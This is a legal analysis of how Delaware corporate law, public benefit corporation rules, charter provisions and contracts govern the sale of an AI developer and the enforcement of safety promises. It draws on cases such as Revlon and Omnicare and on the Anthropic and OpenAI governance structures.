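Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have little freedom to choose a bidder for the public's sake. In 1985 the cosmetics company Revlon, while resisting a bid from Pantry Pride, agreed to sell itself to the investment firm Forstmann Little. Revlon gave Forstmann an option to buy two divisions cheaply, a promise not to seek other buyers and a $25 million cancellation fee. Forstmann's promises in return included supporting the value of notes Revlon had issued, whose holders were threatening to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that once a sale had become inevitable, the directors had to get shareholders the best price and could not give up part of it to help the noteholders. A board that accepted a $50 bid over a $60 one to reduce the public's exposure to dangerous models would be making a similar trade.

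A lower bid can be better than a higher one. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, says that besides price, directors may consider factors such as the bidder's financing and background, questions of illegality, and the risk that the deal will not complete. Suppose the authorities are likely to object to the rival, so that its $60 bid has a 60% chance of completing, and the shares would fall to $30 if it failed. The bid is then worth 0.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $30, or $48 a share, which is less than a nearly certain $50. A poor safety record can reduce the value of the rival's bid if it makes regulators more likely to block the deal. The directors may also consider the bidder's plans for the company, but only for their effect on shareholders, who have no further interest in those plans once they have sold for cash.

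The best-price duty applies when control changes hands. According to Faegre Drinker, that includes a sale for cash, and a merger paid for in securities if the buyer is a private company or a public company with a majority shareholder. An all-share merger into Meta would therefore probably trigger the duty, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of its votes, but one into Microsoft normally would not, because it has no such shareholder. In that case, the developer's board would have more room to choose a partner for its long-term plans, and the developer's shareholders would still own part of the combined business.

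*Paramount v QVC* established that a contract cannot remove the duty. In 1993 the film company Paramount agreed to merge with Viacom, which Sumner Redstone controlled. Paramount promised not to seek other bids, to pay a $100 million fee if the deal failed in certain ways, and to let Viacom buy 19.9% of its shares at a fixed price. QVC then offered more. Paramount's directors argued that their agreement with Viacom restricted their dealings with QVC. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a merger agreement cannot validly stop directors from carrying out their fiduciary duties, and that Viacom had no protected right to terms that did so. Viacom eventually acquired Paramount, but had to raise its bid.

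This is stricter than the English rule in *Fulham v Cabra*, under which directors who honestly thought a promise was good for the company when they made it may have to keep it. In Delaware, the bidder that accepted the safety terms has to allow for a court striking down part of its protection when a better offer arrives.

### *Omnicare* and deals with no way out

The limits on deal protection became clearer when two health care companies, Omnicare and Genesis, competed for NCS Healthcare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes and was in default on about $350 million of debt. Omnicare had offered to buy NCS's assets out of bankruptcy, at prices that would have left shareholders with nothing. Genesis, a smaller competitor, then proposed a merger that would pay the creditors and also give shareholders something.

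Genesis had lost an earlier purchase to Omnicare at the last minute and wanted a deal that no one could break. On 26 July 2002 Omnicare offered $3 in cash for each NCS share, subject to checking NCS's books. Genesis responded by offering its own shares, worth about $1.60 for each NCS share, and set a deadline of midnight on 28 July. The NCS board accepted Genesis's offer because it feared losing Genesis and considered Omnicare's proposal too uncertain.

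Genesis had obtained three terms that together made shareholder approval of its merger with NCS certain. NCS had to put the merger to a shareholder vote even if its board stopped recommending it. The board had no effective right to leave the agreement for a better offer. Two directors, NCS's founders, had irrevocably agreed to vote for the merger. The court's opinion in *Omnicare, Inc. v. NCS Healthcare, Inc.* puts their voting power at over 65%, although by its share counts they owned only about a fifth of the company's stock, because their shares carried ten votes each. Founders of many technology companies have similar arrangements.

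In October Omnicare dropped its conditions and offered $3.50. The NCS board recommended Omnicare's bid and told shareholders to reject the Genesis merger, but the founders had already committed their votes, so the merger would have gone through anyway. The Court of Chancery refused to stop it. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two. The majority held that the combined terms were coercive, because they fixed the outcome of the vote in advance, and preclusive, because no rival could succeed. It also held that the directors needed a way to respond to a better offer and had no power to give that up by contract.

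*Omnicare's Silver Lining* (Laster 2012) describes the "chorus of denigration" that followed the decision. Chief Justice Veasey, who dissented, argued that "certainty itself has value" because a bidder that knows it will get the company may pay more for it. As he saw the facts, NCS had been close to bankruptcy with no other workable offer, and Genesis would have walked away without the lock-up. He objected to judging the board by a higher bid that arrived later. Justice Steele, who also dissented, thought that companies that had bargained hard over a contract should be able to bind themselves. Academic critics added that without certainty some bidders would hold back their best offer or make none.

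Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, disagrees with parts of the ruling but defends its effect on negotiations, because a bidder cannot extract a complete lock-up by threatening to leave if the law forbids one. The later bidding gives him some support. Genesis had called its July bid final, but it raised its offer to $3.50 a share after the ruling. Omnicare then won with a bid of $5.50 and paid Genesis $22 million. But a single contest cannot show how many bidders the rule keeps away, which is the critics' main concern.

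A bidder for an AI developer might offer better safety terms, as well as a better price, if it were sure the deal would close. It might agree to fund more safety research, for example. *Omnicare* limits how much certainty the target can offer in exchange.

Later rulings narrowed *Omnicare* considerably. In *OPENLANE* (2011), the majority holders of a company approved its merger in writing the day after the board signed, though no contract obliged them to. The Court of Chancery declined to stop the deal, even though the board had no right to abandon it for a better offer. A private developer with few shareholders could use the same sequence to lock in a sale within a day, whether the buyer was safety-minded or careless.

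### The usual exception for a better offer

Like their Australian counterparts, listed Delaware companies usually agree not to seek rival bids but keep a fiduciary out. If the directors conclude that a rival bid is superior, they notify the first bidder, which has a few days to match it. If it does not, the target may terminate the agreement, pay a break fee and sign with the rival. This right normally ends when shareholders approve the merger or, in a tender offer, when the bidder accepts the shares.

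Break fees of around 3% of the target's value are common. In the example, that is $150 million, three times the 1% that the UK Takeover Panel might exceptionally allow for a deal of the same size. The rival in effect pays this fee, since it will own the company that owes it, but it was already willing to pay $1 billion more than the first bidder.

Many agreements also let the board change its recommendation after an important, unexpected event other than a new bid. News about the bidder's safety practices may not qualify, because the definition often covers only events in the target's own business. A developer that wants such news to qualify should say so in the agreement.

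A deal can survive a change in the board's recommendation. Section 146 of the Delaware Code allows a company to promise that it will put a matter to its shareholders whether or not the board still thinks it advisable. The promise in *Omnicare* was of this kind and was lawful in itself, but it failed in combination with the founders' votes and the lack of an exit. If the founders of the example developer had committed 35 million of the 100 million votes to the safety-minded bidder, the holders of the other 65 million could still defeat the merger, and a court would be less likely to object. A safety-minded bidder can therefore secure a vote and a good part of the support it needs, but it cannot prevent a majority from refusing to sell.

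### When the target is a public benefit corporation

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public purpose in its charter. Section 362 requires the company to be managed with the same balance. This conflicts with a duty to take the highest price in a sale, but for more than a decade after Delaware created the form in 2013, no court ruled on which should prevail.

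The first ruling came in July 2026 and concerned MPower, a company that lends to international students in the United States. MPower had to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 and was short of money. Two funds that had already lent it about $109 million offered new financing. In return, they could convert the old debt into shares at a final price of $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 funding round. The deal let them raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the shares asked for a vote, but the company never held one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal.

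In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the shareholders' claim. He said the *Revlon* rule does not require directors of a public benefit corporation to get the best price, because that would contradict the statute, but the rule might survive in an altered form as a test for judges. Delaware courts normally review a sale of control under "enhanced scrutiny", meaning they ask whether the directors pursued a reasonable aim by reasonable means. Cook suggested that in a version for public benefit corporations, courts could ask whether the directors balanced the three interests within a range of reasonableness, but he did not decide whether that test applies.

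He did not need to, because section 365(b) gives directors a "safe harbor" from liability. A decision that involves balancing the three interests satisfies their duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook read the last condition as excluding only waste, where the company receives practically nothing for what it gives. The shareholders had accepted that the committee was independent, and in their complaint they challenged only its search for better financing, which concerned one of the three interests.

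This is a substantial change for the board choosing between $50 and $60 a share. Cook quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who wrote that an ordinary board under *Revlon* cannot ask which bidder would be the most responsible steward. A public benefit board can ask this, and it could take advice on how each bidder would handle dangerous models, estimate what the public would gain from the safety promises, and weigh that gain against the $1 billion its shareholders would give up. Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, advise boards to record that they considered all three interests. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) adds that independent committees and advisers are still valuable.

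Several parts of this argument are untested. MPower was short of cash and its board was not choosing between two buyers, so the case did not show how large a discount directors may accept for a public benefit. Cook also cites a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and colleagues, who thought courts might still require a board to maximise the total value of a sale, while deferring to the board on how to divide that value between shareholders and the public. Under that approach, the directors would have to explain why the safety promises were worth the $10 a share they cost. The explanation would be weak if the acquirer could drop the promises a month after completion. The directors' ability to justify the lower bid may therefore depend on whether the promises still bind the acquirer after the sale.

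No court has decided whether a public benefit board could lock up a deal as tightly as NCS did. Section 144 of the Delaware Code, which protects certain deals involving conflicts of interest, expressly leaves judges free to review devices that block a change of control. Section 365(b) has no such exception. A bidder could argue that a decision protected by section 365(b) cannot be a breach of duty, and so gives a judge no reason to block the lock-up. But the directors' duty to balance the three interests continues after signing, and a contract that stopped them from responding to new information would face the objection made in *QVC*. It is safer to keep the exception for a superior offer and write safety terms into the definition of such an offer, as in an Australian agreement.

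The ruling could also change on appeal, and Glover and Korn warn against reading too much into it. The shareholders had not used their right to inspect the company's records before suing, and they had conceded points that better-prepared plaintiffs would contest. A director who expects a job or an investment from the preferred bidder might not count as disinterested, although under the statute, owning the developer's shares does not by itself create a conflict.

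Public benefit status permits directors to prefer the safer bidder but does not require them to. The safe harbor would also protect a board that weighed the safety promises and then took the $60. The public cannot sue to enforce the balance, and shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. $2 million buys about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's November offering price of $83, and a single fund or a group of employees could easily hold that many. Shareholders who sued would still have to overcome the safe harbor that defeated MPower's shareholders.

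Whatever the board prefers, shareholders who want $60 can still vote down the $50 bid.

### Making the bidder complete the purchase

A bidder can also change its mind, perhaps because it regrets the safety terms it accepted. The leading Delaware case on this is *IBP v Tyson* (2001). Tyson, a poultry company, won a bidding contest for the meat producer IBP at $30 a share, then tried to withdraw after IBP reported weak earnings and accounting problems at a subsidiary. Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, found that these did not amount to a material adverse change. He reasoned that a bad quarter was not enough, since a buyer with a long-term strategy should care about a company's earning power over years. He ordered Tyson to complete the acquisition because damages would have been very large and hard to calculate, and because Tyson still accepted that the combination made strategic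 sense.

Delaware courts do sometimes release a bidder from a merger agreement. In *Akorn v Fresenius* (2018), the Court of Chancery allowed the buyer of a drug company to withdraw because the company's earnings had collapsed and its laboratory data was so unreliable that fixing it would have cost about a fifth of the company's value. The buyer of an AI developer that had falsified its safety evaluations might have a similar argument.

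Twitter used the threat of a court order to press Elon Musk to complete his purchase of the company. In April 2022 he agreed to pay $54.20 a share, about $44 billion, and gave up the chance to inspect the business first. In July he said he was terminating the agreement, mainly because Twitter had, he said, understated the number of fake accounts. The agreement set a $1 billion fee for some kinds of failure, but it also let Twitter seek an order forcing him to complete the purchase if the banks' part of the financing was available. Twitter sued, and the court set a trial for October. Shortly before the trial was due to start, Musk offered to go ahead at the original price, and the sale closed on 27 October. The case is evidence of how much pressure a well-drafted clause can create, but it isn't a precedent on when a court will enforce one, because the judge never ruled on the main claim.

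If specific performance is unavailable, for instance because the financing has fallen through, the target can only seek damages, and the company may have lost little more than its costs. If the developer's shares traded at $40 before the $50 bid, the lost premium of $10 a share, or $1 billion in total, is the shareholders' loss. Twitter's agreement tried to deal with this by including the lost premium in the damages Musk might owe.

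A shareholder named Crispo had also sued Musk over the attempt to withdraw, as the National Law Review's *Lost-Premium Damages under Merger Agreement* (2024) recounts. After the sale closed, he asked for legal fees, arguing that his suit had helped bring it about. To decide that request in October 2023, the court had to interpret the lost-premium clause. It reasoned that the company had no right to the premium, so a clause giving the company that money would be an unenforceable penalty. The clause could be enforced only if it gave rights to the shareholders, and any such right had not yet arisen when Crispo sued. The ruling cast doubt on similar clauses in many merger agreements.

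The Delaware legislature responded quickly. Since 1 August 2024, section 261(a)(1) has allowed a merger agreement to make a defaulting party pay an amount based on the shareholders' lost premium. The target can enforce the payment and keep it. Chan and Petrin defend such clauses as economically sensible in *Lost-Premium Damages in M&A*. The example developer could claim $1 billion instead of its expenses if its lawyers write such a clause into the agreement.

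The new section 261(a)(1) covers obligations due before the merger takes effect and the failure to complete it, but not the acquirer's conduct afterwards. If the acquirer completes the merger on time and then cuts safety research below 10% of computing, it owes nothing for a lost premium, because the shareholders have received their $50. A clause that fixed a large payment for that breach would fall outside the section and would still be subject to the ordinary rule against penalties.

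The orders in these cases likewise only enforce the purchase. Strine ordered Tyson to buy IBP but did not tell it how to run the business. Disputes over promises about later management, such as the video game studio case *Fortis v Krafton*, raise different problems. A developer that forces a reluctant bidder to complete may also end up with an owner that has already tried to escape the safety terms. Within about a week of buying Twitter, Musk dismissed roughly half its staff, and in December 2022 the company dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers. Twitter's lawsuit had secured the full price for its shareholders, but nothing in the merger agreement required Musk to keep the council.

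## Can a developer's own charter carry its safety rules through a sale?

The charter of a Delaware company, formally its certificate of incorporation, governs the company regardless of who owns the shares. Changing it takes a shareholder vote, by default a majority of all outstanding votes. This protection weakens in a sale because an acquirer that owns every share can pass the vote alone. The merger agreement can also replace the target's charter on completion, so the acquirer may not need a later vote.

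A charter rule can outlast a sale only if someone other than the acquirer must agree to its removal. Lawyers can write this requirement in several ways. Each is a form of lock-in, a provision meant to keep a rule in force after a change of owner.

### What a merger does to charter rights

Suppose the example developer issues one special share to a charitable foundation, and the charter lets the holder of that share elect three of the seven directors. Section 242 of the Delaware Code protects this right against an ordinary amendment, because the holders of a class of shares vote separately on any charter change that would harm that class's special rights. The foundation holds the whole class, so it can block such a change.

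A merger can get around that vote. In *Warner Communications v Chris-Craft* (1989), Chris-Craft had an interest in Warner preferred shares that a merger with Time would convert into Time preferred shares. Warner's charter gave that class of shares a separate vote on amendments that harmed its rights, and Chris-Craft claimed a vote on the merger. The Court of Chancery rejected the claim because any harm would come from the merger, not from an amendment. In *Elliott Associates v Avatex* (1998), the charter covered changes made "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and the Delaware Supreme Court held that the preferred shareholders were entitled to a vote. The foundation's lawyers would need to include those words in the charter.

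Without them, the foundation could stop a merger only through the board, which must approve the agreement before shareholders vote. Blocking approval would take four of the seven directors, not three, and even those four might support a sale that the foundation opposes, because directors owe their duties to the company and not to whoever elected them.

A charter can also give the foundation a direct right to approve certain decisions, such as a merger or the abolition of the safety committee. Asset sales need to be listed separately, because the charter stays with the seller if an acquirer buys only the models. Delaware law requires a shareholder vote before a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, but a developer that licenses its best model to a rival may not need one.

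Supermajority rules, like class votes, can fail in a merger. If the charter requires 75% of the votes to abolish the safety committee, Delaware law requires the same 75% to remove that rule, so holders of just over 25 million of the developer's 100 million shares can block an amendment that would abolish the committee. But if the rule does not mention mergers, a bidder could put a new charter into the merger agreement and would need only 50,000,001 votes. A rule that does cover mergers would also let the same minority block a sale to a careful owner.

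These rights normally end when the sale completes, because a cash merger cancels the foundation's special share along with the others. If the sale needs the foundation's consent, the foundation can bargain to keep its share while the acquirer takes all the others. It could then continue to elect directors and block amendments under the new owner. An acquirer would probably pay the other shareholders less for a company it could not fully control.

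### Ending the public purpose

Until 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation generally needed the votes of two thirds of its shares to give up that status. The legislature then removed that requirement, and a board resolution followed by a majority of the outstanding votes is now enough unless the charter requires more. For a company with 100 million voting shares, the threshold fell from 66,666,667 votes to 50,000,001. A bidder needs the same majority for the merger, so a single shareholder vote can approve the sale and end the public purpose.

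Owners can also drop a company's public benefit purpose without selling the company. Elon Musk set up his AI company xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. In August 2025, CNBC reported, based on state records, that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, more than a year before the public learned of it.

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, shareholders who sue over the public purpose must hold, on the day they sue, 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, $2 million worth. The $2 million alternative greatly lowers the threshold for the largest listed developers. A block of 846.8 million Anthropic shares is about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, so the total is roughly 17 billion. Two per cent of that would cost about $28 billion at the November offering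 price. A private developer's shareholders must meet the 2% test. At the $500 billion value at which OpenAI restructured in October 2025, they would have needed $10 billion of shares.

Shareholders who believe that a cash sale betrays the public purpose should sue before completion, while they still own shares. A body that exists to guard that purpose may not qualify to sue. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share with no economic rights, which is less than 2% of the company and, on any ordinary valuation, worth less than $2 million.

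### Contracts that restrict the board

A developer can also put a restriction in a contract with a shareholder. The investment bank Moelis & Company had such a contract with its founder, Ken Moelis. It required his advance approval for 18 kinds of decision, which covered most of what a board does. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held these approval rights invalid. Delaware law gives the management of a company to its board, and the judge reasoned that any different arrangement must be in the company's charter. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in January 2026 because the claim had come too late, but the legislature had changed the law by then.

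Section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024, lets a company agree with current or future shareholders that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the approval of named people or bodies. The approving body need not own shares. The example developer could promise its foundation that it will release no model above the risk threshold without the safety committee's consent, and this promise would also bind later boards. A merger alone would not cancel the promise, because the surviving company takes over the target's contracts.

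A new owner might still escape such a contract by amending the charter to give the board sole authority over releases, because a contract term that conflicts with the charter is unenforceable. The contract should therefore also forbid conflicting amendments. It should say that the foundation keeps its rights after it no longer holds shares, because the section covers agreements with shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they sign, so a court could set aside an agreement that they made for improper reasons. An outside tester with no shares cannot be a party to a contract under the section, but the contract can require the company to get the tester's approval.

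### Who could approve a sale of Anthropic

Anthropic combines special share classes with a public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company's listing, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but together at most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
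| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

If a merger goes to shareholders as a general matter, the founders' company can supply the necessary majority with its single Class F share. Public shareholders could not force or prevent a sale. Lichtenberg points out that issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote.

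A hostile bidder therefore could not gain control, even if every shareholder except the founders wanted to sell. It could buy all the Class A shares and still have only 49.9% of the general votes. Class N shares generally convert into Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so buying Amazon's and Google's stakes would give the bidder more Class A shares without raising the limit on that class's votes. The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company.

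The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four votes are enough while all seven founders remain. If no majority agrees, the share follows the Class A shareholders' vote, and only then could public investors decide a sale. For example, if 70% of the Class A votes are cast and 60% of those are in favour, the votes in favour make up 21% of the company's total. If the Class F share splits in the same proportion, it adds another 30%, and the sale passes with 51%.

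The trust's power lies at the earlier stage, when the board considers the agreement. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and if all four oppose a merger, the agreement never reaches shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can choose directors and give advice, but the directors decide on a sale. A headline summary in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) therefore overstates the trust's formal role by crediting it with the power to stop company decisions.

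For now, a friendly sale needs a majority of the board and, in practice, the consent of four founders. Employees' Class E shares also carry a separate vote on specified protections, so a bidder would have to check whether the merger affects any of them.

In late October, shortly before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the same rule applied to a vote on a sale, the trust's directors could have lost. The trust can prevent this by filling the empty seat.

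The earlier charter also required the company to notify the trust before a majority of its shares changed hands or it transferred a sufficiently capable model. loops presumes the notice was meant to let the trust act through its directors. The notice would be useful against a purchase of the models alone, which might otherwise be complete before the trustees heard of it.

### Who could override the trust

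One of the four directors chosen by the trust is a "designated" director. When the trust appoints that person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee.

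With a full board, this designated director could hold the deciding vote. Suppose the director and the founders' three directors favour a sale, while the trust's other three directors oppose it. If the trust wants to replace the designated director, the nominating committee can refer the matter to employees. If employees back the founders, the director stays and the board approves the sale by four votes to three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

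Employees might not vote on safety grounds alone, since many own stock and would gain from a high sale price. But a rival developer could not acquire their votes by hiring them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an employee who joins a competitor loses the Class E stock.

Before the listing, shareholders had a more direct way to change the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, said a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangements without the trustees' consent. The designers called this a failsafe against the trustees' actions, and the required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of earlier versions of the charter, found that changing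 the trust's terms required a vote that met a "Transfer Approval Threshold". By October 2026 the charter no longer contained any such override. loops found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes, and inferred that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was then private.

Anthropic has since filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its registration statement, so a bidder's lawyers can check them for a version of the failsafe. The failsafe's effect would depend on which votes count. If ending the trust took 75% of all general votes, for example, nobody could do it without the founders' 50.1%, and the founders would need about half of the remaining votes. If the Class F share did not count, investors could end the trust without the founders.

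The Class F share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, a bidder with most of the Class A votes could win a shareholder vote on a merger, but would still need to persuade directors chosen by the trust, whose Class T share has no expiry date. The board will also split into three groups that stand for election in different years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. These staggered elections matter most if the Class T share has gone too. Because the groups have two, two and three directors, a hostile bidder would need two annual elections to win four seats.

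The filing also covers the possibility that someone not bound by the company's mission obtains the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, Reuters reports. But the new holder would choose most of the directors, and with the founders' support they could propose and pass an amendment ending the provisions, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

Anthropic amended its registration statement before listing. On 3 November, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) described an amended version that added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. On the day of the listing, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still reported the same division of power, with 50.1% of general votes for the founders and four directors for the trust.

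All this shows who can refuse a sale, but not which sales they would refuse. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement a gamble on the character of five people. Trustees with no money at stake have little reason to be swayed by a premium of $10 a share, but they may find it harder to judge whether a bidder's plans for testing its models are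 adequate.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI gives one body the power that Anthropic divides between its trust and its founders. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the equity. OpenAI agreed in a memorandum with California's attorney general, described by Stokel-Walker, that the foundation keeps the authority to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

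A merger would need the approval of those directors, so the foundation can in effect block one by choosing directors who oppose it or replacing those who don't. It may not be able to approve a sale alone. If votes are proportional to shares, it would need the support of shareholders with about another 24%. Microsoft owned about 27% when the restructuring closed, so the two could then have approved a merger even if every other shareholder opposed it.

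The memorandum also covers the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This gives the committee more power over an individual release than Anthropic's trust has. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the same restructuring, announced a further condition that, on safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

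The commitments that Stokel-Walker reports affect a change of control only indirectly, because they do not set terms for a buyer, such as how much safety research it must fund. A sale that let an acquirer appoint the directors would conflict with OpenAI's promise that the foundation appoints them all. OpenAI would have to get the California attorney general to release it from that promise, or risk a lawsuit. The safety committee would still exist after such a sale, because it belongs to the foundation, but it would have no releases to oversee unless the acquirer accepted its authority.

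The attorneys general can also rely on their general powers over charities. The foundation holds its stake for a charitable purpose, so a state can challenge a sale that gives up control for too little money or for the wrong reasons. The 2025 bid for OpenAI, which the non-profit's board rejected, was an attempt to buy such charitable assets. Ordinary users and OpenAI's employees are not parties to the memorandum and probably cannot enforce it, so its value in a sale depends heavily on elected officials, who may have other priorities or agree to new terms. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement in the event that OpenAI's structure hindered a listing at a reasonable price.

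The foundation may also be less independent of the company than the documents suggest. Many of its directors sit on the commercial company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar of non-profit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the prospect of profits could easily dazzle them. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote. In a contested sale, these two could judge a bid without being directors of the company being sold, but the other foundation directors might outvote them.

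In a law review article on the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. A merger agreement could not abolish a committee required by statute, but the acquirer would still choose its members unless the law also specified who appoints them.

### A promise to help a rival

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, which was a statement of principles and not a certificate of incorporation. It addressed the risk of a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even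 chance that the project would succeed in the next two years. OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements".

To keep this promise, OpenAI might have had to give a rival much of what an acquirer pays for, such as its researchers' work and the use of its computers. But no rival could have enforced it. Like a published safety framework, the promise was a unilateral statement, and OpenAI would have judged for itself which projects were value-aligned. A plan to agree on details later is also usually too uncertain to be a contract. The non-profit's directors could have treated the clause as a guide to their charitable mission, and an attorney general might have cited it as evidence of what the mission meant, but either use would have had much less force than a court order to assist a competitor.

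When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's obligation to its 2018 charter ahead of their financial stake. The agreements would have made it harder for investors to sue if OpenAI had stopped competing. They protected directors who chose to help a rival, but gave no one the power to make them do so.

In November 2023, after dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive, OpenAI's directors approached Anthropic, a competitor, about a merger, but Anthropic's chief executive declined, according to Reuters. Whether or not the directors had the clause in mind, they soon lost the power to act on it. Employees and investors revolted, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

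## Who can hold the acquirer to a promise after completion?

Suppose two years after the example sale, the acquirer halves the computing power it gives to safety work. It has broken its promise, but a court acts only if someone with standing, the legal right to bring a claim, sues. The developer has standing as a party to the deal agreement, but it now belongs to the acquirer and is unlikely to sue. Many deal agreements also allow only the parties to enforce them, which excludes employees, outside testers and members of the safety committee.

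Without such a clause, the law would let some outsiders sue. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets a person who is not a party enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit that person and nothing in the contract shows that the parties intended otherwise. The contract must identify the person by name, class or description. US courts similarly let outsiders sue if the parties meant to benefit them, but not if they merely happen to benefit. The example acquirer's promise to spend 10% of research computing on safety does not mention anyone, so a researcher who lost access to processors would probably have no claim in either country. The sellers therefore have to choose an enforcer and write its rights into the agreement.

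### The sellers' representative

The sellers bargained for the promises, so they are the obvious people to enforce them. When a company has hundreds of former shareholders, the agreement usually appoints one representative, often a specialist firm, to deal with the acquirer for all of them. One such firm, Fortis, sued the games company Krafton over a studio it had bought. Since August 2024, section 261(a)(2) of the Delaware Code has expressly allowed a merger agreement to give a representative exclusive authority to enforce shareholders' rights.

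The representative needs a right that survives completion, access to information about the acquirer's conduct, and money for lawyers. Sellers typically set aside a modest fund for disputes about the price, but that fund would not pay for a long case about safety research. The representative also acts for people who have been paid and may prefer more money to a court order. If the acquirer offered them $50 million to waive the release promise, many would accept. The agreement can prevent this by requiring a foundation's consent to any waiver.

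Sellers who have suffered no financial loss will have difficulty claiming damages, but this does not always prevent a court from ordering performance. In *Beswick v Beswick*, a coal merchant sold his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's wife £5 a week once she was widowed. The nephew paid her once and stopped. She could not sue in her own name because she was not a party to the contract, but she could sue as administrator of her husband's estate. The estate had lost nothing, so damages would have been nominal. In 1967 the House of Lords held that such damages were inadequate and ordered the nephew to make the promised payments. Sellers who obtain a safety promise for the public's benefit are in a similar position, although a court can order a weekly payment much more easily than a research programme.

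### A foundation, a subsidiary board or an outside evaluator

A foundation can outlast the sellers' interest in the company, but to sue, it must be a party to the deal agreement or to a separate deed with the acquirer. In England, a promise in a deed is enforceable even if the foundation gave nothing in return, and the foundation has 12 years to sue after a breach, compared with six under an ordinary contract. Delaware's usual limit is three years, but the parties to a written contract involving at least $100,000 can extend it to up to 20 years.

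The foundation also needs a right to inspect records, and enough money of its own to use it. If the sellers gave it 0.5% of the $5 billion price, it would have $25 million. A foundation that relied on annual grants from the acquirer would have a reason to stay quiet. So would one that held the acquirer's shares, since a successful lawsuit might lower their value.

A subsidiary's board could also enforce the promise if the acquirer cannot freely replace its directors. A board is not a legal person, so its directors normally sue in the company's name, and a sole shareholder can usually remove them first. The agreement therefore has to fix who appoints the directors, authorise them to sue the acquirer and give them a budget for litigation. Unilever accepted an independent board when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and the two later fought in court over that board's powers.

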